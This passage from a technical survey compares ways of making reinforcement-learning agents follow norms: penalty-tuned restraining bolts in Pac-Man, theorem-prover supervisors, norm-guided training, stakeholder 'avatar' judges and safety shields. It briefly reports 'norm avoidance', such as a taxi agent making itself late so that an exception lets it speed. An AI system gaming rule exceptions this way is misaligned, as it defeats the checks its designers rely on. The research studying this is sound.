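Neufeld and colleagues give up strict priority, so a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one. This avoids Huemer's dilemma, but it requires specifying how much of one norm is worth how much of another.

### A score for comparing policies

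They express these exchange rates in a formula that scores a whole policy π:

ζ(π) = E[G / G_max] + Σ b^w(i) · E[(Mᵢ − vᵢ) / Mᵢ].

G is the total reward from one game, and G_max is the highest possible total. For norm i, vᵢ is the number of violations in a game and Mᵢ is the largest possible number, so the fraction is 1 for a game without violations and 0 for a game with Mᵢ violations. The rank w(i) is a whole number, higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The base b, which is at least 1, determines how much each step in rank matters.

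In HungryVegetarian, the hungry norm has rank 2 and Pac-Man can break it once per game, while the ban on orange ghosts has rank 1 and Pac-Man can break it twice. With b = 10, the penalty is 10² = 100 for breaking the hungry norm and 10/2 = 5 for each orange ghost, so one hungry violation counts as much as 20 orange ghosts. The ratio is 200 to one with b = 100 and two to one with b = 1. An earlier theorem by Sherali and Soyster shows that a large enough b reproduces a strict ranking, provided a solution that respects the ranking exists.

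Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. To test how much this choice matters, they selected the best policy for each value of b from those they had already trained for HungryVegetarian. Raising b reduced hungry violations only marginally and considerably increased violations of the ban on orange ghosts, so a strict ranking would have slightly improved compliance with the first norm and made compliance with the second much worse. The game score also rose with b, because each extra ghost brings 200 points.

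### Searching for penalty weights

The agent learns from the task reward minus a penalty for each violation, not from the score, which ranks finished policies. Neufeld and colleagues used a standard search program to find penalties that lead to a high-scoring policy. The program tries a set of penalties, measures the resulting score and generates new sets similar to those that scored well. For each norm base they ran 100 trials, with every penalty between 50 and 5,000. In each trial they trained five policies and tested each on 1,000 games.

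Unlike the exact method, the search needs no model of the game, but it takes a lot of training. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a norm base whose 500 policies each train that long takes about 2,500 core-hours.

For the vegan norm, larger penalties reduced both violations and game scores until both levelled off. The search selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost is worth. In HungryVegan, too large a penalty for eating ghosts made Pac-Man break the hungry norm more often, so the penalty has an upper limit, as one would expect when norms conflict.

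If we ignore discounting, the scoring formula already implies a penalty for each norm. Like the agent's objective, it is a weighted sum of reward and violations, and multiplying it by G_max gives a penalty of G_max · b^w(i) / Mᵢ for norm i. For the vegan norm this is 1,795 × 10 / 4, or about 4,500. For the hungry norm in HungryVegetarian it is 179,500, far outside the range of the search. A perfect learner could use these penalties without searching, but a real one may learn badly from a penalty a hundred times larger than the highest possible game score. The search therefore also has to find penalties that suit the algorithm, and penalties tuned for one algorithm may therefore not work for another.

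As a check, Neufeld and colleagues returned to the merchant environment and ran the search for an agent with an ordinary Q-table. The search found different penalties from the exact method, which looks for the smallest penalties that suffice, but the merchant learned the same policy.

Penalties can also change during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use automata to detect violations and turn them into penalties, but they adjust the policy with a Lagrangian scheme. In such a scheme, the weight on violations typically rises while the agent exceeds a set limit and falls when it stays below. They report consistently fewer safety violations and competitive performance in two simulated environments, one of them the driving simulator CARLA. A designer who reuses a rule this way has to set a tolerable level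 of violations instead of a penalty for each one.

### Two algorithms with the same penalties

For each norm base, Neufeld and colleagues tuned the penalties with whichever algorithm had done better in preliminary runs, then reused them with the other. They trained 20 new policies per combination and tested each on 10,000 games. The table gives averages per game for agents that receive the list of features. "Forbidden ghosts" excludes blue ghosts where the permission applies.

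| Norm base | Tuned with | Hungry violations: DQN | PPO | Forbidden ghosts eaten: DQN | PPO | Games won: DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.65 | 0.73 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 84% | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | – | 0.009 | 0.005 | 93% | 89% |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | – | 0.053 | 0.024 | 90% | 88% |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.12 | 0.06 | – | – | 82% | 83% |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 18% | 82% |
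| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 89% | 86% |
| HungryVegetarian, other penalties | DQN | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 90% | 86% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 77% | 90% |

(The first row counts violations by agents without a bolt, as if the norms applied to them.)

The vegan norm transfers well. With the bolt, Pac-Man eats fewer than one ghost per hundred games under either algorithm, compared with more than 360 without it, and wins slightly more often.

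The vegetarian results look just as good on violations alone, and PPO seems to be the better learner, but the PPO agent also eats fewer of the blue ghosts it is allowed to eat, at 0.73 per game against 1.90 for the DQN agent. Neufeld and colleagues think the features make it hard for PPO to tell the two ghosts apart. An agent that can't distinguish them can avoid most violations by leaving both alone, but it then gives up the 200 points for each blue ghost. The PPO agent scores 963 points on average against 1,214 for DQN, and the blue ghosts account for nearly all of the difference.

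The two algorithms differ most in HungryVegan. Under PPO, Pac-Man breaks the hungry norm in about 4% of games and eats 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the ideal of one. Under DQN, with the same automata and penalties, it breaks the higher-priority norm in 41% of games and wins only 18%.

The 41% violation rate understates how poorly the DQN agent follows the hungry norm. The agent eats a ghost in at most 9% of games, so in about half of all games it neither eats a ghost nor breaks the norm. Those games must end before the score reaches 100, which is the norm's only deadline. Among the games in which Pac-Man either eats a ghost in time or reaches 100 points without eating one, the agent breaks the norm in at least four out of five.

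HungryPenaltyVegan contains the same conflict, and its penalties also come from a search with PPO, yet the DQN agent breaks the hungry norm in only 12% of games there and wins 77%. DQN's failure on HungryVegan therefore does not show that it cannot handle conflicting norms. The two norm bases differ in the duty to stand still and in the penalties, since each had its own search. The penalties for HungryVegan may suit DQN badly, but DQN also did much worse than PPO in the preliminary runs, where Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by hand. A search with DQN for this norm base could show whether the penalties are the cause, but they do not report one.

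HungryVegetarian is clearer evidence that the right penalties depend on the learner. When Neufeld and colleagues replaced the first set of penalties with an alternative, the DQN agent broke the hungry norm less than half as often and ate only a quarter as many orange ghosts. The PPO agent ate slightly fewer orange ghosts but broke the hungry norm more often, in 6.8% of games instead of 4.8%. The search had tuned the first set for DQN, yet the alternative is clearly better for DQN by the scoring formula. Each trial used only five policies, so a lucky batch can make mediocre penalties look good.

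### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues tested image inputs with DQN only. Violations of the vegan norm were again rare, at about one in 1,100 games, and the win rate was 88%. Under the vegetarian norm base, Pac-Man ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, twice as many as with features. They attribute this to the scared ghosts' colours, a very pale orange and a very pale blue. Converting the images to greyscale probably makes the ghosts even harder to tell apart, because they then differ only in brightness. The automaton correctly punishes Pac-Man for each orange ghost, but the offence and the permitted act look almost the same in the images the network receives.

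With the hungry norm alone, the image agents broke the norm in 14% of games, close to the 12% for DQN with features, but won only 65%. The best run broke the norm in 7% of games and won 86%. An image agent can therefore learn this norm, but does not do so reliably when training is repeated under the same bolt.

Training on images did not produce policies that performed well for the three norm bases that combine the hungry norm with a ban on eating ghosts, and Neufeld and colleagues left these norm bases out of the results. They blame the delay between the choice and the penalty. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, the penalty for breaking the vegan norm arrives at once, but if it ignores the ghosts, the penalty for breaking the hungry norm arrives only when the score reaches 100, perhaps many steps after the last good chance to catch one. The agent has to learn to accept an immediate penalty to avoid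 a later one.

The delay may also explain some of DQN's trouble with features. The standard DQN update covers one step of play, so information about a late penalty moves back through the game one step at a time. PPO usually evaluates an action over a longer stretch of play.

Unlike these agents, the deep Q-learning agents in *NormGym* received no automaton states, and penalties barely improved their compliance. They trained separately for each norm, from features or images. Some of the norms depend on history, such as a rule that an agent must visit a zone before it sits down. Without a record of the visit, an agent may be unable to tell from the scene whether it is allowed to sit. The agents also trained for only one million steps, in a busier world than Pac-Man's, so the lack of automaton states is only one possible cause of their poor compliance.

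A network can use automaton states to determine whether a duty is still outstanding, but the penalty doesn't arrive any sooner. Neufeld and colleagues propose giving the agent earlier feedback by adapting potential-based reward shaping, which rewards partial progress. Other researchers already use this technique with reward machines, but Neufeld and colleagues expect that, like the original bolt, it would need changes to work with norms.

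## Normative supervisors: a theorem prover between the policy and the action

An agent with a restraining bolt has to learn each norm, and the learning can fail. A normative supervisor instead sits between a trained policy and the agent's actions. At every step, it works out which actions the norms forbid and lets the policy choose only from the rest. In principle, a designer can change the norms, or apply the same norms to a different policy, without further training.

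*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced the supervisor, and *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested it at greater length. The norms are written as logical rules rather than as an automaton, and a theorem prover applies them again in every state.

### Defeasible deontic logic

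Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In a defeasible logic, new information can overturn a conclusion. Defeasible deontic logic combines the two, and builds a norm base from four elements:

- A strict rule, a → b, has no exceptions. If something is a sparrow, it is a bird.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ b, holds unless something speaks against it. If something is a bird, it normally flies.
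- A defeater, a ⇝ b, can block the opposite conclusion but cannot establish b. Learning that a bird is a penguin stops us from concluding that it flies.
- A superiority relation, written r₁ > r₂, says which of two conflicting rules wins.

The prover accepts the conclusion of a defeasible rule if the rule's conditions hold and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is overridden by a higher-ranked rule that also applies. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the prover accepts neither conclusion.

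In this scheme, an obligation or prohibition becomes a defeasible rule whose conclusion has the form O(…), and a permission becomes a defeater that blocks a prohibition. Computing all the conclusions takes time linear in the size of the rule set, which is one reason Neufeld and colleagues chose this logic.

### One move in Pac-Man

Suppose Pac-Man stands at (2, 3) and a scared ghost stands two squares to the north at (2, 5). The norm base contains only the *vegan* norm, which forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor receives the positions, the ghost's condition and the list of possible moves, which are North, South, East, West and Stop. Its translators turn the situation into facts and the norms into rules:

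- r₁: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → north-range
- r₂: ⇒ O(¬eat)
- r₃: scared, north-range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬North)

The ghost is in *north-range* because it and Pac-Man could both enter (2, 4) on the next move. Pac-Man cannot know which way the ghost will go, so Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that might eat a ghost as eating it. The theorem prover, a program called SPINdle, then reasons as follows:

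1. Both conditions of r₁ are facts, so *north-range* holds.
2. r₂ has no conditions, and no rule supports eating the ghost, so O(¬eat) holds.
3. All three conditions of r₃ now hold, and no rule requires going north, so O(¬North) holds.

The supervisor deletes North from the list, and the policy takes whichever of the other four moves has the highest Q-value.

A designer could add a permission for a Pac-Man that has already eaten a ghost, r₄: violated ⇝ O(eat). If *violated* is a fact, r₄ blocks step 2. Step 3 then lacks a condition, so North stays on the list. The designer could restore the prohibition by ranking r₂ above r₄. If r₂ were a strict rule, r₄ would have no effect.

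When the norms forbid every available move, the supervisor looks for a "lesser evil". It assumes each move in turn is obligatory, then counts the rules that apply under that assumption and the rules that the assumption defeats. The move's score is the first count minus the second, and the policy chooses among the moves with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that the command that conflicts with the fewest others should prevail. The score weights all rules equally, so a designer who writes one prohibition as two rules can accidentally double its influence.

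The same procedure handles contrary-to-duty obligations. In one state from the experiments, a scared ghost stood directly east of Pac-Man and another stood around a corner to the northwest, so West, East and Stop could each end with Pac-Man eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. West and East then each broke two norms and Stop broke only one, so the supervisor recommended Stop.

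### Constitutive norms

Rules r₁ and r₃ connect going north to the vegan norm, which doesn't mention it. They derive from constitutive norms of the form "in context c, x counts as y". The merchant's rule that unloading in a dangerous area counts as negotiating has the same form.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used such rules to apply one abstract norm, that Pac-Man must be benevolent, in two mazes. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The first maze, a 5 × 3 grid, had only a blue ghost. The second was much larger and also had an orange ghost, so Neufeld added one rule, that eating the orange ghost also counts as eating a person, and left the duty of benevolence unchanged.

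In both mazes, Neufeld put the supervisor over an ordinary Q-learning agent that had learned to play without any norms.

| Maze | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one ghost | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Small, one ghost | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Large, two ghosts | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Large, two ghosts | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |

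The agent therefore complied well with the norm in both environments, though neither policy had been trained to follow it. But supervision ruined the agent's performance in the small maze and hardly affected its win rate in the large one, so a norm's effect on performance in one environment is a poor guide to its effect in another.

Moving between the two mazes was easy because they belong to the same game. The supervisor generates rules like r₁ from the current coordinates at every step, so they need no rewriting for a new maze, but a game without a grid would need new ones. The designer also has to notice new elements, such as the orange ghost, and add rules for them. Without the extra rule, Pac-Man could have eaten that ghost and the supervisor would have recorded no violation.

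### Changing the norms over a trained policy

The 2022 study with Bartocci and colleagues varied the norms instead, in a maze of 20 × 11 squares with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The agent trained for 250 games without norms and then played 1,000 games under each norm base. Its policy was "hungry", meaning it had learned to hunt scared ghosts. Here the *vegetarian* norm forbids eating blue ghosts and allows eating orange ones, the reverse of the 2026 version.

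| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding risky squares | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, "cautious" | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, "over-cautious" | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
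| Vegan, "all or nothing" | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan, "switch" | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by more than 97% without changing the win rate. Deleting half of that norm gave the vegetarian norm base, and Pac-Man went back to eating orange ghosts without retraining. With a normative restraining bolt, the same change would have required retraining and probably new penalties.

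The last two norm bases contain permissions that depend on the past. Under "all or nothing", a Pac-Man that has eaten one ghost may eat any others. Under "switch", it may eat only others of the same colour. To support these permissions, Neufeld and colleagues let the supervisor keep certain facts, such as *violated*, for the rest of the game. This memory is very limited. Neufeld (2024) notes in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the logic cannot accommodate temporal obligations, so it cannot directly express the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset, which an automaton can express with only three states.

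Pac-Man broke the norms 55 times under "all or nothing" and 57 times under "switch", while it ate 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase to the learner, which collected more reward from ghosts and so led Pac-Man into more situations where it had to eat one. If so, the policy was not fixed in these two tests, so they don't cleanly test new norms over an old policy. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

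The study also varied the policy. A "safe" policy, which had never learned to tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones, avoided both. It ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 20 under the vegan norm. The hungry policy's count fell from about 1,740 to 43. With the same norms, prover and maze, the hungry policy therefore committed about twice as many violations as the safe one.

### The violations that remained

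The supervisor logs each state in which it finds no compliant action, so Neufeld and colleagues could look up what had gone wrong. Almost every time, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on either side. Once in 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. The team also proved that these are the only two situations in which Pac-Man cannot comply with the vegan norm. The proof assumes two ghosts, which cannot block all three exits of a junction. A third ghost would create traps that the proof does not cover.

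The supervisor misses another kind of violation entirely. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's square at the same moment, the game first makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule forbade the move.

Neufeld and colleagues used the logs to write a new norm that keeps Pac-Man away from the squares where a vegetarian might get caught. In a first test of 100 games, with an agent trained for only 100 games, the new norm removed the only violation. After 250 games of training, the agent obeyed the vegetarian norm in all 1,000 test games without the addition, probably because it no longer wandered into the dead end, which contains no food. More training did not help with the vegan norm. In the 2021 tests, an agent with a hungry policy ate no ghosts in 100 games under this norm, whereas the better-trained hungry agent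 ate 43 in 1,000. A supervisor can remove a bad move, but the policy may already have taken the agent somewhere with no good moves left.

The new norm is also less portable than the vegan norm because it lists dangerous squares by their coordinates. In another maze, someone would have to find the traps and write a new list.

### No foresight

The "cautious" norm base shows the main weakness of this design. It forbids Pac-Man to enter the squares with power pellets, so that no ghost ever becomes scared. Pac-Man doesn't need these pellets to win, but its win rate fell to 13.9%. One reason is that the forbidden squares created four new places where ghosts could trap it. The other is that the policy knew nothing of the ban. It kept choosing to go through the forbidden square, the supervisor kept deleting that move, and the second-best move was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then waited in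 front of the pellet until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. (Under the "over-cautious" norm base, which closed off whole regions containing necessary food, no policy could have won.)

Neufeld illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose route includes a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and the car must turn around, although a planner that accounted for the rule would have chosen another route. The 2024 paper adds that if the street leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule whatever it does. The supervisor allowed the car to get into this position because each step on the way was legal.

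The second objection concerns computation time. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97, to evaluate a state in the vegan tests, and the rare search for a lesser evil took about 46. The rule sets seldom had more than 50 rules. These times are short enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues expect difficulties for agents that must process a lot of data very quickly.

### The supervisor's verdicts as a training signal

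One answer to the first objection is to let the agent learn from the supervisor. In norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the prover checks each action during training, and the agent receives a reward of −1 if the action was forbidden. The agent learns a separate Q-function for these penalties, and either ranks compliance above the task or combines the two in a weighted sum.

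The size of the penalty doesn't matter under the ranking, because doubling it doubles every policy's total and the same policy still has the smallest. The weighted sum still requires a suitable weight.

In the small maze, agents trained this way won 82.0% of their games and ate 0.142 ghosts per game. They played far better than the ordinary agent did under supervision, but their compliance was much worse. Adding the supervisor to the norm-trained agent improved both play and compliance, with 86.3% of games won and one ghost eaten in 1,000 games. Neufeld traced that violation to the coincidence at the power pellet.

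In the large maze, a table of Q-values was impractical, so the agent estimated them from a few features of the situation, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Strict ranking failed here because Pac-Man stayed on its starting square, where it ran no risk of eating a ghost. With the weighted sum, it played normally and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, slightly fewer than the ordinary agent under supervision.

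Neufeld then changed the norms to permit Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. The table shows how each kind of agent performed in the large maze under the changed norms.

| Agent | Inputs distinguish colours | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with norms, no supervisor | No | 0.018 | 0.017 | 1,226 |
| Trained without norms, supervisor | No | 0.831 | 0.000 | 1,351 |
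| Trained with norms, no supervisor | Yes | 0.813 | 0.020 | 1,424 |

The agent in the first row could not tell the ghosts apart, so it could not learn the permission and went on avoiding both. The agent in the second row could not tell them apart either, but the supervisor has its own description of the state and removed only the moves towards orange ghosts. A supervisor can therefore enforce a norm that depends on facts the agent never perceives, as long as someone supplies them, whereas a norm that works through training can depend only on what the agent's inputs reveal. Once Neufeld gave the agent trained on the norm separate inputs for the two colours, it learned the permission and scored better than the supervised agent, though it still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.

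### Counting violations

Norm-guided training handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Neufeld tested it on the pacifist merchant, which should avoid danger but give up its goods if attacked. The merchant avoided the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first. Once it was in danger, every action broke at least one norm and received the same penalty of −1. Fighting was therefore penalised no more than negotiating, and it left the merchant with more to sell.

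The 2024 paper corrects this by also recording how many norms each action breaks. In each state, the merchant now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations over the whole run, where a step that breaks several norms still counts as one.
2. Of these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. Of these, it takes the action with the highest expected task reward.

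Fighting violates two norms and unloading violates one, so the merchant unloads. But the count only decides between actions that tie in the first stage. If fighting made a later violation even slightly less likely, the first stage would select fighting regardless of the count. Exact ties are rare in worlds with random events.

Neufeld also had to redefine violation. The original supervisor recognises a violation only when the prover derives that the action itself is forbidden, which is why r₃ derives a ban on going north from a ban on eating. This works badly for obligations. Suppose the merchant can negotiate either by unloading or by singing. If the duty to negotiate makes both obligatory, and the merchant can do only one thing at a time, then the obligation to do one forbids the other. Under the new definition, the prover assumes that the merchant has taken an action and derives everything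 this action counts as. The action is a violation if the resulting facts leave an obligation unfulfilled. Unloading and singing each count as negotiating, so either fulfils the duty. A designer can now write "x counts as y" as an ordinary rule for both bans and duties, which makes constitutive norms easier to replace for a new agent.

The 2024 paper changes the environment once. Neufeld trained a merchant under the same norms on a map with four dangerous areas instead of two, where avoiding the second area meant crossing two more later. The trained merchant chose to enter the second area and gave up its goods each time bandits attacked. A supervisor that looked only one step ahead would have kept it out of the second area and so caused an additional violation.

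### Replacing the prover with a table

Training for thousands of episodes requires an enormous number of calls to the prover, often with identical queries. Neufeld avoids these repeated calls with a "normative filter", a table that the prover fills in before training. The table lists the number of violations for each action under every combination of the labels that the norms mention. For the pacifist merchant, the table took 484 milliseconds to build, and training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds.

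The table doubles in size with each additional label. At 1.1 milliseconds per proof and with five actions, computing it would take about an hour and a half for 20 labels and more than two months for 30. Neufeld suggests leaving out combinations that never occur, which would help if someone knows which combinations these are.

The filter can also replace the prover in supervising an agent that has finished training. Like an automaton, it refers only to labels and actions, not to squares on a map. The same table should therefore work on any map with the same labels and actions, without new proofs, though Neufeld did not test this. Changing the norms requires a new table but no new training.

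Norm-guided training gives up this advantage, because the agent has to learn again whenever the norm base or the environment changes. Neufeld and colleagues had originally listed retraining from scratch as a drawback of building ethics into learning. The trained agent also can't explain a violation as the supervisor can, because a Q-value does not record which rule applied. Neufeld proposes restarting the prover only when the agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero, to produce a report on that state. Keeping the supervisor on after norm-guided training restores the check at every step, but the agent will plan well only for the norms and environment it trained with.

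### A judge for the training period

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds on Neufeld's training method but replaces the prover with a panel of "avatars". Each avatar is a small set of rules that represents one stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. After each action, the avatars judge the resulting state, but they do not choose or filter actions.

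For each norm, the avatars' arguments form a graph in which some arguments attack others. For example, the taxi company's avatar attacks the ban on stopping on the road by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi, and the police avatar attacks that argument if there is a parking place nearby. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. If there is an empty car park next to the taxi, the police avatar's argument defeats the exception and the ban stands, so a taxi that has stopped on the road receives −1. The exceptions serve the same purpose as defeaters in Neufeld's logic, but different parties can contribute them without first agreeing on a single rule book.

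After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' rules private. An investigator can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms were in force. The agent can also train with an extra input for each norm that lets an operator force the norm on or off later. An operator cannot add a new norm this way, because the agent never learned what the new norm would require.

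Benoît Alcaraz, who wrote the thesis, tested this design on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid, with three norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The norms stayed the same across four environments:

| Environment | Change |
|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The starting point, with a penalty for each step |
| Taxi-B | A different task reward, with no time penalty before the pick-up and 50 points for collecting a passenger |
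| Taxi-C | An override that randomly keeps the speeding ban in force, with a probability of 10%, when an exception would lift it |
| Taxi-D | A new map on which crossing one square of pavement makes a tempting short cut |

Alcaraz also compared an agent that always ranks compliance above reward with one that accepts a small number of expected violations, δ, in exchange for more reward. Suppose one action has an expected reward of 10 points and no expected violations, and another has an expected reward of 15 points and 0.2 expected violations. The strict agent takes the first, and an agent with δ = 0.3 takes the second. Because the tolerance applies separately to each decision, individually acceptable violations can add up over a long journey, as in Huemer's example of the two car trips.

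In Taxi-A, the agents quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to the best reward possible without violating a norm. The thesis varies the task reward, the map and how the agent chooses actions while keeping the norms fixed, which few other studies do. But both agents trained separately in Taxi-A, Taxi-B and Taxi-C, so those runs test whether the same norms work with retraining. A taxi that moved to another city after its avatars had gone could rely only on its learned policy.

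Exceptions also let an agent game the norms instead of following them, a problem Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that may speed when it is late has a reason to make itself late. The judge would record no violation, because the exception would apply by the time the taxi speeds.

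## Shields and policy repairs computed from rules

A normative supervisor checks only the next move, so an agent can follow the rules at every step and still reach a state where every move breaks one. Looking further ahead requires a model of what the environment may do. A shield computes its list of allowed actions from a rule and such a model. If the model is right, a shielded agent never breaks the rule, whatever it has learned and whatever its task reward is. Because this guarantee depends on the model, it matters who supplies the model and what happens when the environment no longer matches it.

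### From automaton to allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in five steps:

1. They translate the rule into an automaton with safe and unsafe states. The rule has to be a safety specification, which means that every violation occurs at some definite step.
2. They write an abstraction of the environment. This is a second automaton that accepts every sequence of labels and actions the real environment can produce. It may be coarse and accept sequences that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do.
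3. They combine the two automata into a game. At each turn the environment picks the next labels and the agent picks an action.
4. They mark every position that breaks the rule as lost. Then they mark every position from which the environment can force the agent into a lost one, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining positions form the winning region.
5. In each winning position, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

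*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a position in the game as a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the model and q is a state of the rule's automaton. A change in the environment affects only s, but the winning region depends on both s and q.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a running example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the highest permitted level is 99. It forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because users can draw off 3 litres before the valve can reopen.

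The rule contains neither 93 nor 4. If a stronger pump delivered up to 3 litres per second, the rule's automaton would stay the same, but the limit for opening the valve would fall to 90. If users could draw off 2 litres per second while the pump guaranteed only 1, the tank could run dry even with the valve open. The winning region would then be empty, so no shield could enforce the rule.

### The same rule on a calm and a windy day

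The merchant's ban on dangerous squares, □¬danger, has an automaton with two states, *Safe* and *Violated*. An example map has three rows and five columns. In the top row, the merchant's home is at the left end, the market is at the right end, and a boulder fills the middle square. The middle row is open road, and every square in the bottom row is dangerous.

On a calm day each move goes where the merchant intends, or nowhere if something is in the way. Only the bottom row is lost, so the shield blocks only South in the middle row. The merchant goes down to the road, passes below the boulder and climbs to the market.

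On a windy day, a gust may push the merchant one square south after any move. We can solve this new game by hand. The bottom row is lost, as before. In the square below the boulder, going North leaves the merchant where it is, and a gust may then push it into danger. The other three moves may also end in danger, so this square is lost too. From every other square in the middle row, the merchant can escape by going North, because a gust can at worst push it back to where it started. No more squares are lost, so the calculation ends.

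| Position | Allowed on a calm day | Allowed on a windy day |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | All four moves | North, East, West |
| Middle row, with an open square above | North, East, West | North |
| Middle row, below the boulder | North, East, West | No safe move |

The shield for the windy day keeps the merchant out of danger but also away from the market, because the only path there passes below the boulder. The automaton and the labels are the same on both days.

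Using the calm shield on a windy day would be worse than using no foresight. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. Suppose a gust harmlessly pushes the merchant from the top row to the middle row. The calm model has no such event, so the game moves to a position that the agent has already won, and from then on the shield allows every move, including South into danger. A designer who expects changes should have the system raise an alarm when an observation contradicts the abstraction.

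### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is correct in that no run breaks the rule and the agent always has at least one allowed action, as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction permits. It interferes as little as possible in that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, no later choice could rule out a violation after that action.

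Neither proof depends on the task reward or the learning algorithm. The merchant that spares the trees under a penalty of 104 learns to fell them when the market price doubles, but a shield for the same ban removes the *extract* action whenever the merchant is beside a tree, at any price. Alshiekh and colleagues put shields on Q-learning, Sarsa and deep Q-networks. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game that the network learned from screen images, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing without changing the learner's performance. The shield took its inputs from the simulator's state rather than from the images.

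The guarantee also requires correct labels, a start inside the winning region and actions that have the effects the model describes. If a new agent can jump two squares, its shield must therefore be computed from a new game. But how much the model matters depends on the norm. A merchant beside a tree can always do something other than extract wood, so a shield for this ban can be computed without a map. For a ban on ending up in certain places, the shield needs a model of where each move may lead.

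A deadline can also be a safety specification, because a late merchant breaks the market norm at a definite step. Suppose the sun sets at step 12 and every move succeeds. The shield then allows any detour that leaves the merchant at most 11 − t steps from the market at step t. If the sun sets two steps earlier, the limit becomes 9 − t. The supervisor's logic could not express this norm directly. But the shield needs a model of when the sun sets, and if that model allows sunset at any moment, the shield cannot guarantee that a merchant still on the road will arrive in time.

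A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or wait for the agent to choose and replace the action if it is not allowed. The second method works even with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. The policy may still perform badly with the shield, like the supervised Pac-Man that waited in front of a forbidden power pellet. If the agent is still learning, it must generally receive the shield's current state as an extra input to keep the usual convergence guarantees.

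### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield designed for the worst possible wind may block every useful move. Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if it is safe enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an MDP is to satisfy a formula. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such shields can scale because they use only the safety-relevant part of the environment and can leave out, for instance, the price of ore.

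Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition. Let P(s, a) be the probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the actions

{ a : P(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ },

where θ is the tolerated risk. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action whose P(s, a) is within a small margin κ of the highest value.

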